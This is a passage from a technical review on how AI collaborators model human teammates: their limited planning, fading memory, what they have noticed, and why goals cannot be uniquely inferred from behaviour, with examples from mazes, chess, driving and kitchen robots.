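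Fitting the model means adjusting $R$ and $\eta_i$ together to make the observed actions as probable as possible. Planning afresh for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still return an answer. A three-step search completes the one-step and two-step searches on the way, so a single run to the largest budget supplies every term in the sum.

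Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated walkers in a maze with five exits. The walkers looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves in new positions. The Boltzmann model predicted 20% and gave all five walkers nearly the same $\beta$. Jacob and colleagues generated the routes with the same planner they then fitted, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

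With human data, the gap almost disappeared. One experiment used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener must pick it out. A speaker may call a purple patch "blue" after realising that the listener could take "purple" to mean one of the others. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A purely literal reading of the words already reached 83.3%, so there was little room for improvement. The fitted budgets were more informative than these scores, because the weakest players came out as purely literal speakers, while stronger ones sometimes anticipated how the listener would understand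 them.

For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines before moving. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million human moves to judge positions, and also used about 75,000 moves labelled with players' ratings and time limits. With players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17% of moves. A rival model that varied how much players trusted their first impression of a move predicted 43.77%, and a network that copied human moves without any search predicted 42.06%. The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as one would expect if they measure how far people think. However, these budgets describe groups of players, and a collaborator has to judge one teammate from far fewer moves.

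### Planning part of the way

People also act on partial plans and think again when those run out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this behaviour. The simulated person searches through possible futures up to a randomly drawn limit, then heads for the most promising situation found so far. They search again only when they reach the end of that partial plan or something unexpected happens. The search is slightly random, so it sometimes explores poor options.

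Their main example is a maze of locked doors and coloured gems, where each key works only once. Someone who wants the blue gem uses their only key on the first door in the way, without realising they needed to collect two more keys beforehand. The gem is now out of reach. A method that allows for partial planning still treats the blue gem as the most likely goal, whereas one that assumes people pursue only achievable goals would rule it out. A collaborator that understands the failed plan could bring a key.

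To infer the goal, the computer keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person reaches its end, gives more weight to guesses that match what the person did, and drops those that no longer fit. It sometimes reintroduces a goal it had dropped, or replans from the point where a guess went wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of eight people who watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noise model. On one route, the walker went back for a second key, which made sense only if they wanted the blue gem. The noise model kept rating the yellow gem as more likely, because it gives a fairly high probability to undoing an earlier move by mistake. The comparison with viewers' judgements shows that the model resembles the way people interpret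 others' plans. To check whether it also matches how people plan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on routes that five people produced. Three quarters of the way through a route, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time with three gems to choose from, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task with five possible words. Both human studies were small pilots.

People whose planning is limited can also make ordinary slips. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version that models both. The simulated person estimates $Q$ from a limited search, then uses those estimates to make a Boltzmann choice among actions.

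How far ahead someone plans may also depend on what is happening around them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network weights the planners according to the current situation.

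This model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers' on road scenes kept out of training. A standard method that assumes people plan to the end predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. When Kim and colleagues kept the mix of planners fixed within each episode, accuracy fell to 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting foresight change from moment to moment accounts for part of the gain. Behaviour cloning did best, at 68.9% and 79.4%, so it would be the better choice for a collaborator that has recordings from the same task and only needs to predict the next action. The planning model also estimates what people want, which could help in a new task, but Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their tasks.

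When a vehicle was close, the model gave more weight to short-sighted planners for pedestrians and to far-sighted ones for drivers, so a designer can't assume that danger shortens planning. A collaborator also shouldn't rely heavily on such an estimate for one person, because the measure of how much each driver's foresight changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement).

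### A memory that fades

Zhu and colleagues use a memory process $f_\theta$ to explain why a teammate might look at a shelf, walk away and come back a minute later to look again, which a short planning horizon would not explain. The parameter $\theta$ sets how fast the person forgets. After each step, every stored sighting of an important object has probability $\theta$ of being replaced by a blank, so the person remembers everything at $\theta=0$ and forgets at once at $\theta=1$. At $\theta=0.4$, a single sighting survives three steps with probability $0.6^3$, or 22%. Someone who stored three sightings that long ago has a 52% chance of still having at least one, so a forgetful person benefits from looking several times.

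If $\tilde o_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are the remembered versions of past observations and actions, the person's belief at time $t$ is

$$\tilde b_t(s_t)\;\propto\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}}p(s_0)\,O(\tilde o_0\mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{t}O(\tilde o_i\mid s_i)\,T(s_i\mid s_{i-1},\tilde a_{i-1})$$

The sum runs over every possible history of the world and gives more weight to those that fit the remembered record. With an intact memory, it gives the same answer as the ordinary step-by-step update. When a memory goes blank, one of the $O$ terms changes, which changes the belief.

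The person then makes a Boltzmann choice using the $Q$ computed for this biased belief. Zhu and colleagues learned a separate $Q$ for each forgetting rate, so the simulated person takes their own poor memory into account when planning.

One test of the model used a T-shaped maze. The simulated person starts in a hallway, can step down to see an object such as a ball, and then has to walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. They see only the nine squares around them and earn more for finishing sooner. With a perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At $\theta=0.4$ they look for longer before setting off. At $\theta=0.7$ they sometimes forget on the way and turn back to check again. At $\theta=1$ they pick an arm at random without looking. The extra looking and the walk back are sensible responses to forgetting, though they would seem like errors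 to an observer who assumed a perfect memory.

### Estimating the forgetting rate from behaviour

The collaborator sees the person's actions and observations but has to infer both $\theta$ and what the person still remembers. Zhu and colleagues do this with a *nested particle filter*, which keeps several guesses at $\theta$ and, for each one, several possible versions of the person's memory. At every step, the filter lets each version decay at its own rate, computes the resulting belief, and checks how probable the person's actual move is under that belief. It gives more weight to memories that make the move probable and to guesses at $\theta$ whose memories predict the move well on average.

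Suppose the collaborator is considering only $\theta=0$ and $\theta=0.7$, with equal probability, and the person turns back to look at the object again. Someone who remembers the object would do this 2% of the time, and someone who has forgotten it 80% of the time. Under $\theta=0.7$, the filter holds two imagined memories, one intact and one blank, so the average probability of turning back is 41%. Seeing the person turn back raises the probability of $\theta=0.7$ from 50% to 95%, and the blank memory now has 98% of the weight between the two. The collaborator has learned that the person is forgetful and has probably forgotten this object.

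In simulations covering 11 forgetting rates from 0 to 1, the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. The filter sometimes took a while to distinguish nearby values. When the true rate was 0.4, for instance, 0.4 and 0.6 both looked plausible for a time, because people with either rate often act alike.

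These conditions were favourable because the simulated people forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed, and the true rate was always one of its candidate rates. The paper is also inconsistent about the inverse temperature, which it writes as τ. In its formula, a high value makes choices more reliable, as $\beta$ does, but the appendix describes high values as making actions more random. The main results use $\beta=3$. Inference was slower and less accurate at 10, but it is unclear whether this was because the simulated people's choices had become more random or more reliable.

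### Choosing between a reminder and advice

Zhu and colleagues then trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. At each step it could stay silent, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go. It received a reward when the person reached the right arm, a small penalty for a reminder, and a larger penalty for direct advice. The assistant learned which kind of help to give through reinforcement learning, while fixed rules determined the content.

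The assistant rarely spoke to people with forgetting rates up to 0.3. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave considerably more reminders and more advice. From 0.9 upwards, it shifted towards direct advice, because a memory refreshed by a reminder has at most a 10% chance of surviving the next step. The assistant also timed its messages to the task. In a sample run, moderately forgetful people got reminders near the end of a trip, just before they had to choose an arm, while those who remembered nothing got a single piece of advice at the last step.

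The experiments used simulated people, not real ones. The assistant could see the whole maze, knew how it worked and knew the form of the person's memory, so it had to infer only the forgetting rate and the current contents of memory. Zhu and colleagues also assumed that the person would always believe a reminder and would follow advice only when unsure what to do. Real people may ignore a correct reminder or follow bad advice. Zhu and colleagues report which help the assistant gave, but not how much it improved the person's performance.

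An assistant can also learn about a person's limits from the suggestions they turn down. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program. A sweeping rewrite may be better than a small patch but take too much effort to check. If $\Delta V$ is the improvement in the user's eyes and $d$ is the size of the change, the user accepts with probability

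$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\Delta V-\rho\,d^{2}]\big)}$$

where $\rho$ measures how hard this user finds it to evaluate large changes. Suppose that $\beta=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and the improvement equals the size of the change. The user is then more likely than not to accept any change smaller than 2. The assistant would learn most about $\rho$, however, from proposing a change of about 3, which the user would accept only about 17% of the time. Very small changes say little about $\rho$ because almost anyone can check them, and very large ones say little because almost everyone rejects them.

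Zhu, Katt and Kaski built an assistant that looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each answer. When large changes were hard to evaluate, it got simulated users to their preferred result 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the user in the same way but looked only one proposal ahead. When large changes were easier to evaluate, looking further ahead brought no benefit. These results, too, come only from simulation.

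### Computing time and data

The noise model is fast only if $Q$ is fast to compute. To infer a goal, the collaborator needs $Q$ for every goal the person might have, in every situation that might arise. Computing these values in advance for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' gem maze, which has about 100,000 states, took 55 minutes, and the calculation had still not converged. Their partial-planning method needed 3.3 seconds to start and averaged 0.86 seconds per step. In a taxi task with only 125 states, the noise model was faster, at 0.16 seconds per step compared with 2.55 for partial planning.

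The unfinished calculation also explains much of the noise model's poor accuracy in the larger tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran another version that was given the states the person would visit and could focus its computation on them. Three quarters of the way through the simulated routes, this version ranked the right goal first more often than partial planning did in all four tasks. A real collaborator wouldn't have this information, so the practical advantage of partial planning is that it avoids computing plans nobody will follow.

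The other methods require more computation. Kim and colleagues' model took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round of training as the standard method, because it has to train a planner for every depth. Zhu and colleagues trained 11 policies, one for each forgetting rate, before the filter could start. The time for each filter update is proportional to the number of imagined memories, the number of states and the length of the record. This scales far better than exact inference, whose computation grows faster than exponentially, but the updates still get slower as the interaction goes on.

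A designer who knows the task can model partial planning and fading memory without recordings of people, as with the noise model, but must make assumptions about how people search or forget. Jacob and colleagues needed millions of chess moves, mostly to learn how to judge positions, and Kim and colleagues needed recordings of about 50 people for each road task.

### Tests with people

Knowing what a person already knows can improve an assistant's help. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch four simulated drones and click on any reading that became critical. A briefing beforehand told them about some of the problems to come. One voice assistant announced each problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time. The other shortened its alerts for problems the person already expected, saying "battery low" without naming the drone, and used the time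 saved to mention others. People detected more problems, and detected them sooner, with the second assistant. However, the experimenters used the briefing to control what each person knew, so the assistant did not have to infer what anyone remembered or how far ahead they planned.

Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, gave an AI partner a model of human memory and tested it with people. The model assumes that people value an option by averaging the results they remember from similar choices, with recent memories counting for more. For two equally relevant results, one from the previous round and one from four rounds ago, the standard settings give the recent one about 88% of the weight and the older one 12%, leaving out random variation. In the task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning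 building, and the number of people they rescue depends on both choices. The AI partner used the memory model to predict which room the human would choose, then chose the best room for itself based on that prediction.

In simulations, the predicting partner did better than one that ignored its teammate, but it did not do better with 194 people. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, teams with the predicting partner averaged 0.64 and teams with the other partner averaged 0.65. A partner that chose at random reached 0.54, and one that played optimally reached 0.86.

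The likely reason is poor predictions. With standard settings for everyone, the memory model was right at most 65% of the time, when a coin toss would have been right half the time. After Seow and colleagues fitted the settings to each person, accuracy reached 80% by the fifth block of three rounds. However, they fitted them afterwards, using all of each person's choices, which a partner would not have had at that stage. When they replayed the recorded choices with the fitted models, the predicting partner did better in rounds where the two rescuers should have split up. The recorded people could not react to their new partner, so a live test would still have to show that a collaborator can learn a teammate's settings quickly enough to use them.

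## Estimating what a teammate has noticed

A collaborator in a kitchen or a car has to work out what its teammate knows from where that person has been and looked. The voice assistant in Das and colleagues' drone study did not have to do this.

### Tracking what the teammate could see

The simplest method assumes that people know about whatever has been in front of them. The collaborator keeps its own picture of the world, $b^R$, and a second picture, $\hat b^H$, which stands for the teammate's beliefs. At each moment $t$ it updates both:

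$$b^R_t=U\big(b^R_{t-1},\,\Phi(o_t,F^R_t)\big),\qquad \hat b^H_t=U\big(\hat b^H_{t-1},\,\Phi(b^R_t,F^H_t)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is everything there is to see, and $F^R$ and $F^H$ are the robot's and the human's fields of view. The filter $\Phi$ keeps only the objects inside a field of view, and the rule $U$ updates the previous picture to match those objects.

When the robot moves the bowls to the right shelf behind the teammate's back, it updates its own model of the world at once. Its model of the teammate's beliefs still has the bowls on the left, because they are outside the teammate's field of view. Once the teammate turns towards the right shelf, the bowls pass through the filter and the two models agree again. Until then, the robot can compare the models to find what might be useful to mention.

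The rule $U$ is harder to write than the filter, because seeing a bowl on the right shelf doesn't tell you which bowl it is. In their partially visible version of *Overcooked*, Kolb and Feigh match objects in three passes. The first pairs objects that have stayed where they were, the second pairs each remaining object with the nearest remembered one of the same kind, and the third looks for objects that have turned into something else. For example, if a new soup contains two tomatoes and an onion, then two known tomatoes and a known onion no longer exist.

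Kolb and Feigh recruited 42 people online and kept 30, dropping those who got every awareness question wrong or failed to cook a soup. Each person played in four kitchens for up to 90 seconds, with a pause for questions every 30 seconds. They later replayed the recorded games to estimate each player's beliefs, used handwritten rules to turn those beliefs into answers, and compared these with the answers the player had given. For instance, to predict how many more soups a player thought the team could make, a rule counted the ingredients and plates the player had seen. A matching answer scored one point, and a near miss on a location scored half.

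The predictions matched people's answers roughly 50% to 75% of the time, but a robot that assumed its teammate knew the true state of the kitchen would have predicted the answers almost equally well. Players had quickly seen most of the changes that mattered for the questions, so the game produced few of the false beliefs that this method can detect. Most of the disagreement probably arose because players failed to attend to an object that had come into view, misunderstood it or forgot it before the question came.

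Kolb and Feigh expected the predictions to get much worse when the robot could see less. They replayed the games with 14 different fields of view for the robot and found no significant difference between good and poor visibility (p > 0.1 in every comparison). Tracking is easier in the game than in a real kitchen, because the robot starts with correct information about the kitchen, no new ingredients arrive and the other cook is always visible. With only 30 players, the comparison could also have missed a moderate decline.

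They also gave the estimated picture to the language model GPT-4 and asked it which answer the player would choose. When the robot had a full view, GPT-4 scored higher than the handwritten rules, but the difference was only suggestive (p = 0.09). When the view was limited, the two scored almost the same. GPT-4's practical advantage is that it can answer questions nobody has written a rule for. The robot in the game followed a fixed routine and did not use the estimates, so the study does not show whether using them would improve teamwork.

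### A house where most things have moved

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from a flat grid to a simulated house. In the simulation, a person leaves the house tidy, and while they are out the children throw a party that puts most objects in new places. The person comes home, walks through the rooms and then wants to start a task such as cooking. A robot with a colour and depth camera follows them for about a minute.

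The robot detects objects and places them on a map it already had of the tidy house. It estimates what the person can see from the direction their hips and shoulders face, because head direction is hard to measure reliably from across a room. It checks which objects on its own map lie in that direction without a wall in between. If it loses sight of the person, it assumes a plausible route between where it last saw them and where it sees them next, and updates its estimate of their beliefs along that route.

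This update changes the estimate only when an object comes into view. A person who sees that the left shelf is empty learns that the bowls are gone, but the estimate of what they know stays the same until they see a bowl somewhere else. A POMDP could treat the empty shelf as an observation.

To compare two pictures $A$ and $B$ of the same $N$ objects, Kolb and colleagues measure how far one would have to move the objects in $A$ to reproduce $B$:

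$$D(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\;\min_{f}\sum_{o\in A_c}\lVert o-f(o)\rVert$$

For each class $c$, such as bowls, $f$ pairs every object in $A$ with one in $B$ so that the total distance is as short as possible. Suppose the teammate is correct about the ladle but believes that two bowls are on the left shelf, when both are on the right shelf three metres away. The total is 6 metres, and dividing it by the 3 objects gives a distance of 2 metres. Swapping the two bowls would not change this result, because the measure treats objects of the same class as interchangeable.

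On average, the estimated beliefs placed each object 0.356 metres from where the simulated person believed it was. The person's beliefs differed considerably more than that from the true state of the house, so here, unlike in the cooking game, tracking visibility did better than assuming that the person knew everything. Kolb and colleagues replaced parts of the robot's perception with perfect data from the simulator, but the error stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 metres. Much of it came from the simulator, which does not report exactly where its cameras point. Even a tour of a house in which nothing had moved gave an error of up to 0.25 metres.

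An average does not show how the error is spread. In a house with 20 objects, an average error of 0.36 metres could mean that the person is slightly wrong about where every object is, which would hardly matter when looking for a bowl. It could also mean that one object is seven metres from where the person thinks it is.

The robot then used the two pictures to list the objects whose location the person had wrong, and used a small language model to pick the ones that mattered for the chosen activity. When the model was given one object at a time, 77% of the objects it picked were relevant, and it picked 41% of the relevant ones (precision 0.77, recall 0.41). When it was given the whole list at once, precision fell to 0.56 and recall rose to 0.86. Kolb and colleagues preferred the one-object prompt because they expect people to mind a missing reminder less than a wrong one, but they did not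 test this with people. The scores measure only relevance, judged against a handmade list of objects for each of nine activities, and not how often the robot was right that the person needed telling.

Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real mobile robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation. The simulated person noticed every visible object and matched moved objects to remembered ones by the same rule as the robot. Real people will miss some of what is in front of them, so the error with a human teammate could be much larger.

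Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" and "not seen" with a degree of confidence, which could depend on how long an object was in view and at what angle. If a glance at the right shelf has a 60% chance of registering, a teammate who has glanced at it once has a 40% chance of still not knowing about the bowls. After two independent glances, that falls to 16%. The collaborator would need data on people to set these probabilities.

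### Looking is not noticing

Eye tracking gives a more precise field of view than hips and shoulders, but it still does not show what a person has taken in. Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, explain that gaze can overstate or understate what a driver has noticed. A driver whose attention is elsewhere may look straight at a cyclist without becoming aware of them, which is called *inattentional blindness*. The eyes also pass over many things during *saccades*, the rapid jumps from one point to the next, when people take in almost nothing new. But drivers also notice some vehicles out of the corner of their eye and remember others they are no longer looking at.

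A system could learn the relation between gaze and awareness from examples, but someone first has to label what each person had noticed. In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) got these labels from outside observers. Twenty-three people watched driving videos while their eyes were tracked, and looked out for hazards as a safety driver in an autonomous car might. In some sessions the video was blurred, upside down or overlaid with text to read, so that people would miss more. Observers then watched almost 54,000 short clips with the viewer's gaze marked on them, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the viewer was aware of a particular spot.

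From the video and the gaze data, a neural network learned to produce a map $M(x,t)$ of how aware the viewer was of each spot $x$ at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gopinath and colleagues built several assumptions about attention into its training. One term penalises the network unless awareness fades slightly from one frame to the next:

$$\sum_{x,t}\big((1-\epsilon)\,M(x,t)-M(x,t+1)\big)^2$$

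The small number $\epsilon$ sets the rate of forgetting. Other terms raise awareness wherever the viewer is looking, shift it along with moving objects, and keep the total roughly constant, since a person who attends to one thing has less attention for the rest. Awareness of the road ahead therefore fades over several seconds when the viewer turns to read a block of text.

With moderately noisy gaze data, the network's mean squared error against the observers' ratings was 0.138. A simpler method, which blurred recent gaze points and moved them along with the scene, had an error of 0.425. This was a weak baseline, because answering 0.5 for every spot could never give an error above 0.25. A more serious limitation is that the observers were also guessing from gaze. If a viewer stared at a pedestrian without noticing them, the observers would probably have rated the viewer as aware, and the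 network would have learned the same mistake.

### Asking drivers to report what they notice

Biswas and colleagues got their labels from the drivers themselves. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a new vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler. Four buttons on the left were for vehicles, one for each direction, and four on the right were for pedestrians and two-wheelers in the same directions. An object counted as unnoticed until the computer could match a button press to it, and became unnoticed again if it returned after leaving the driver's view for long enough. The 80 drives produced about 340 minutes of data, and every route included at least one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

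The prediction model receives an outline of every traffic object in view and the driver's gaze over the last ten seconds. The gaze appears as dots that fade with age, without saccades. A neural network then labels each pixel as "aware", "unaware" or "background", and each object takes the label that most of its pixels have. Because the network processes the whole scene at once, it takes 11 milliseconds however many objects there are.

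Biswas and colleagues tested the model on 16 drives by people who had not contributed to its training. A rule that counted an object as noticed if the driver had looked at it in the last ten seconds was right 46.9% of the time. Calling every object unnoticed would have been right 53.0% of the time. An earlier method based on hand-designed features reached 65.5%, and the new model reached 72.3%. The gaze rule may have done so badly partly because it ignored looks more than ten seconds old, and a driver who noticed a car 15 seconds ago can still be aware of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, because Biswas and colleagues had to rebuild it without some of its features and trained it on only about 15% of the training data.

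Biswas and colleagues' model found 77% of the objects that drivers had not noticed, and 73% of the objects it flagged were in fact unnoticed. Out of 100 objects, about 53 would be unnoticed. A driving assistant that alerted the driver to every flagged object would mention about 41 of these, miss 12 and give about 15 needless alerts. In practice, an assistant would also consider which objects are dangerous. The researchers have not yet tested the model in an assistant.

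Button presses are also imperfect labels. A driver who notices a cyclist but is too busy braking to press the button counts as unaware. Drivers who have to report every new vehicle may also search the road more thoroughly than usual, although Biswas and colleagues designed the task to leave natural gaze undisturbed. When a press could have referred to several objects, human reviewers chose among them partly from the driver's gaze, so those labels depended on the same data that the model uses to predict them.

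*Quantitative Evaluation of Driver's Situation Awareness in Virtual Driving* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses no such labels and computes a single awareness score for a whole drive from how often the eyes moved to a new object, how long they stayed there and how predictable their movements were. Fourteen people drove the same virtual route four times and tried to hold a steady 40 km/h. The score correlated with smooth driving at 0.69, while two common measures, gaze rate and dwell time, showed no significant correlation. However, the road had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and nobody asked the drivers what they had noticed. The only evidence that the score measures awareness is its correlation with good driving, so it may instead reflect a calm driving style.

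### Is situation awareness a folk concept?

Critics have long made a similar complaint about situation awareness. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that researchers who study people at work rely too readily on *folk models*, common-sense explanations that sound scientific. Its main example is the complacency that automation is supposed to cause in operators. Dekker and Hollnagel object that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the concept down into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

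*Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) summarises the charge that explaining errors by a loss of situation awareness is often circular. An investigator attributes an error to the loss, and the only evidence for the loss is the error. In the kitchen, the investigator would say that the teammate went to the wrong shelf because they lacked awareness, and would know they lacked it only because they went to the wrong shelf. Dekker later added that the term encourages people to blame individuals for faults in the system around them. Endsley rejected this and argued that measuring awareness helps designers improve the system.

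Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the original criticism in 2008, citing many experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports. They also argued that claims about awareness can be proved wrong, and that awareness is distinct from performance. For example, a cook can know where the bowls are and still drop one, or can pick the right shelf by luck.

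This reply succeeds only where researchers measure awareness separately from performance, as they do with SAGAT but not with Jiang and colleagues' score. A collaborator can also defend the narrow claim that a teammate believes the bowls are on the left much more easily than a general claim about the teammate's awareness. The narrow claim is the kind of measurable detail that Dekker and Hollnagel ask for, and asking the teammate one question could show it to be false.

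Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance. A collaborator that only has to keep out of the way could follow this advice and predict its teammate's movements directly, but if it has to decide what to tell its teammate, it needs to estimate what the teammate does not know.

### How far SAGAT can serve as the truth

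Researchers still disagree about how closely awareness and performance are linked. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's review of 243 studies. Of the studies that used objective measures of awareness, 89% found that those measures predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, so awareness and performance shared about a fifth of their variance.

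Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise this review for selecting results by statistical significance. In a study with 20 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging only the significant results from studies of that size would therefore give at least 0.44, even if the true correlation were much lower. Endsley and Sasangohar respond that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness should matter for which aspects of performance. A separate analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive association. Some link between awareness and performance therefore seems likely, but correcting a teammate's false belief will not always improve the team's result.

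A designer who wants to check a human model against SAGAT answers needs to know whether those answers show what people believe. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, rates SAGAT as the most thoroughly validated technique of its kind. It also warns that all the supporting evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, though these cover many studies by other researchers.

SAGAT answers also depend on memory. A player who saw the robot move an onion but cannot recall it when the screen goes blank will answer like a player who never saw the move. Kolb and Feigh's players probably gave many such answers, and a collaborator that tracks only visibility would predict them incorrectly. Players can also guess correctly on multiple-choice questions, and with four options, someone who knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time.

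Each answer also applies only to the moment of the pause. A driving assistant needs to know when the driver first became aware of a pedestrian, because an alert is useful only before then. Experimenters could find this out by pausing more often, but that would break up the drive. With the *Situation Present Assessment Method*, they ask questions aloud during the task, without pausing it, and time the replies. With *Daze*, drivers answer questions about an event shortly after passing it, such as whether they noticed any emergency vehicles. Both methods cover only a few objects, and Daze makes drivers look away from the road to answer.

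Kolb and colleagues know of no dataset that records what people were aware of as they moved around a realistic house or workplace. Until somebody collects one, designers can check visibility tracking in these settings only against simulated people.

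## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals, limits and false beliefs

A collaborator that cannot measure what its teammate has noticed could try to infer it from what they do. The difficulty is that one pattern of behaviour fits many explanations. Suppose a bowl is worth $v$ points to the teammate, who thinks it is on the left shelf with probability $b$ and otherwise on the right. Going left is then worth $bv$ and going right $(1-b)v$, so the Boltzmann model gives

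$$P(\text{left})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(2b-1)\,v)}$$

If the teammate goes left on 73% of trips, the collaborator learns only that $\beta(2b-1)v$ is about 1. The teammate may want the bowl badly ($v=10$) but be only 60% sure where it is, or be 90% sure and want it much less ($v=2.5$), with $\beta=0.5$ in both cases. They may also be 90% sure, want it badly and choose carelessly ($\beta=0.125$). Observing more trips of the same kind would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't favour any of these explanations.

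Designers usually apply Bayes' rule to goals and beliefs together, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does. When every action is as likely under one explanation as under another, the odds between the two stay where the designer first set them.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. In a task with 10 situations and 3 actions, 20 numbers describe everything the person does, but by Rawat and Rust's count, it takes 321 numbers to describe the person's rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to and discounting of the future.

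Some of the ambiguity remains even when the collaborator knows the teammate's beliefs and way of choosing. Let $h(s)$ be any number attached to each situation $s$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The reward

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

produces exactly the same behaviour as $r$. Take $h=5$ for holding a bowl and 0 for having empty hands. Reaching into the left cupboard, where the bowls are, then earns a bonus of nearly 5, which the teammate pays back on putting the bowl down. The two rewards come apart once the robot moves the bowls to the right. A collaborator that learned $r_h$ still credits the bonus to reaching left, and predicts that a well-informed teammate will want to.

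### Three people who behave identically

The problem gets worse when the collaborator does not know how the teammate reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the person's biases and limits. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They then build three pairs that fit any policy whatever. In the kitchen, with a teammate who always goes to the left shelf, the pairs look like this:

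| Teammate | Value of left | Value of right | How they choose | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Always the best action | Clearing the way to the left shelf |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Always the worst action | Steering them to the right shelf |
| Without a goal | 0 | 0 | By habit | Nothing |

The same recipe works in every other situation: 1 point for whatever the person does there and 0 for the alternatives, the same values with the signs reversed, or 0 for everything. So watching the teammate in more kitchens doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict every move.

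When explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so the shortest program for the policy alone is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. A few more lines turn that program into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are among the simplest explanations available.

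A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than some unrealistic ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and where it applies. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture. Length also depends on the programming language used to write the explanation, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, so they restrict the claim to languages that express a few basic operations briefly. With fewer assumptions, they also show that reversing both the goal and the planner in any explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

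People nevertheless judge each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a machine needs such *normative assumptions* too. The designer of a kitchen robot makes one just by ruling out teammates who try to fail, but still has to decide whether a false belief, a short plan or a taste for sandwiches explains what a teammate does.

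### The cost of a wrong human model

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how well a computer infers people's goals when its designer gives it the wrong model of their behaviour. The study simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the computer treated a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength gave better results than the Boltzmann assumption.

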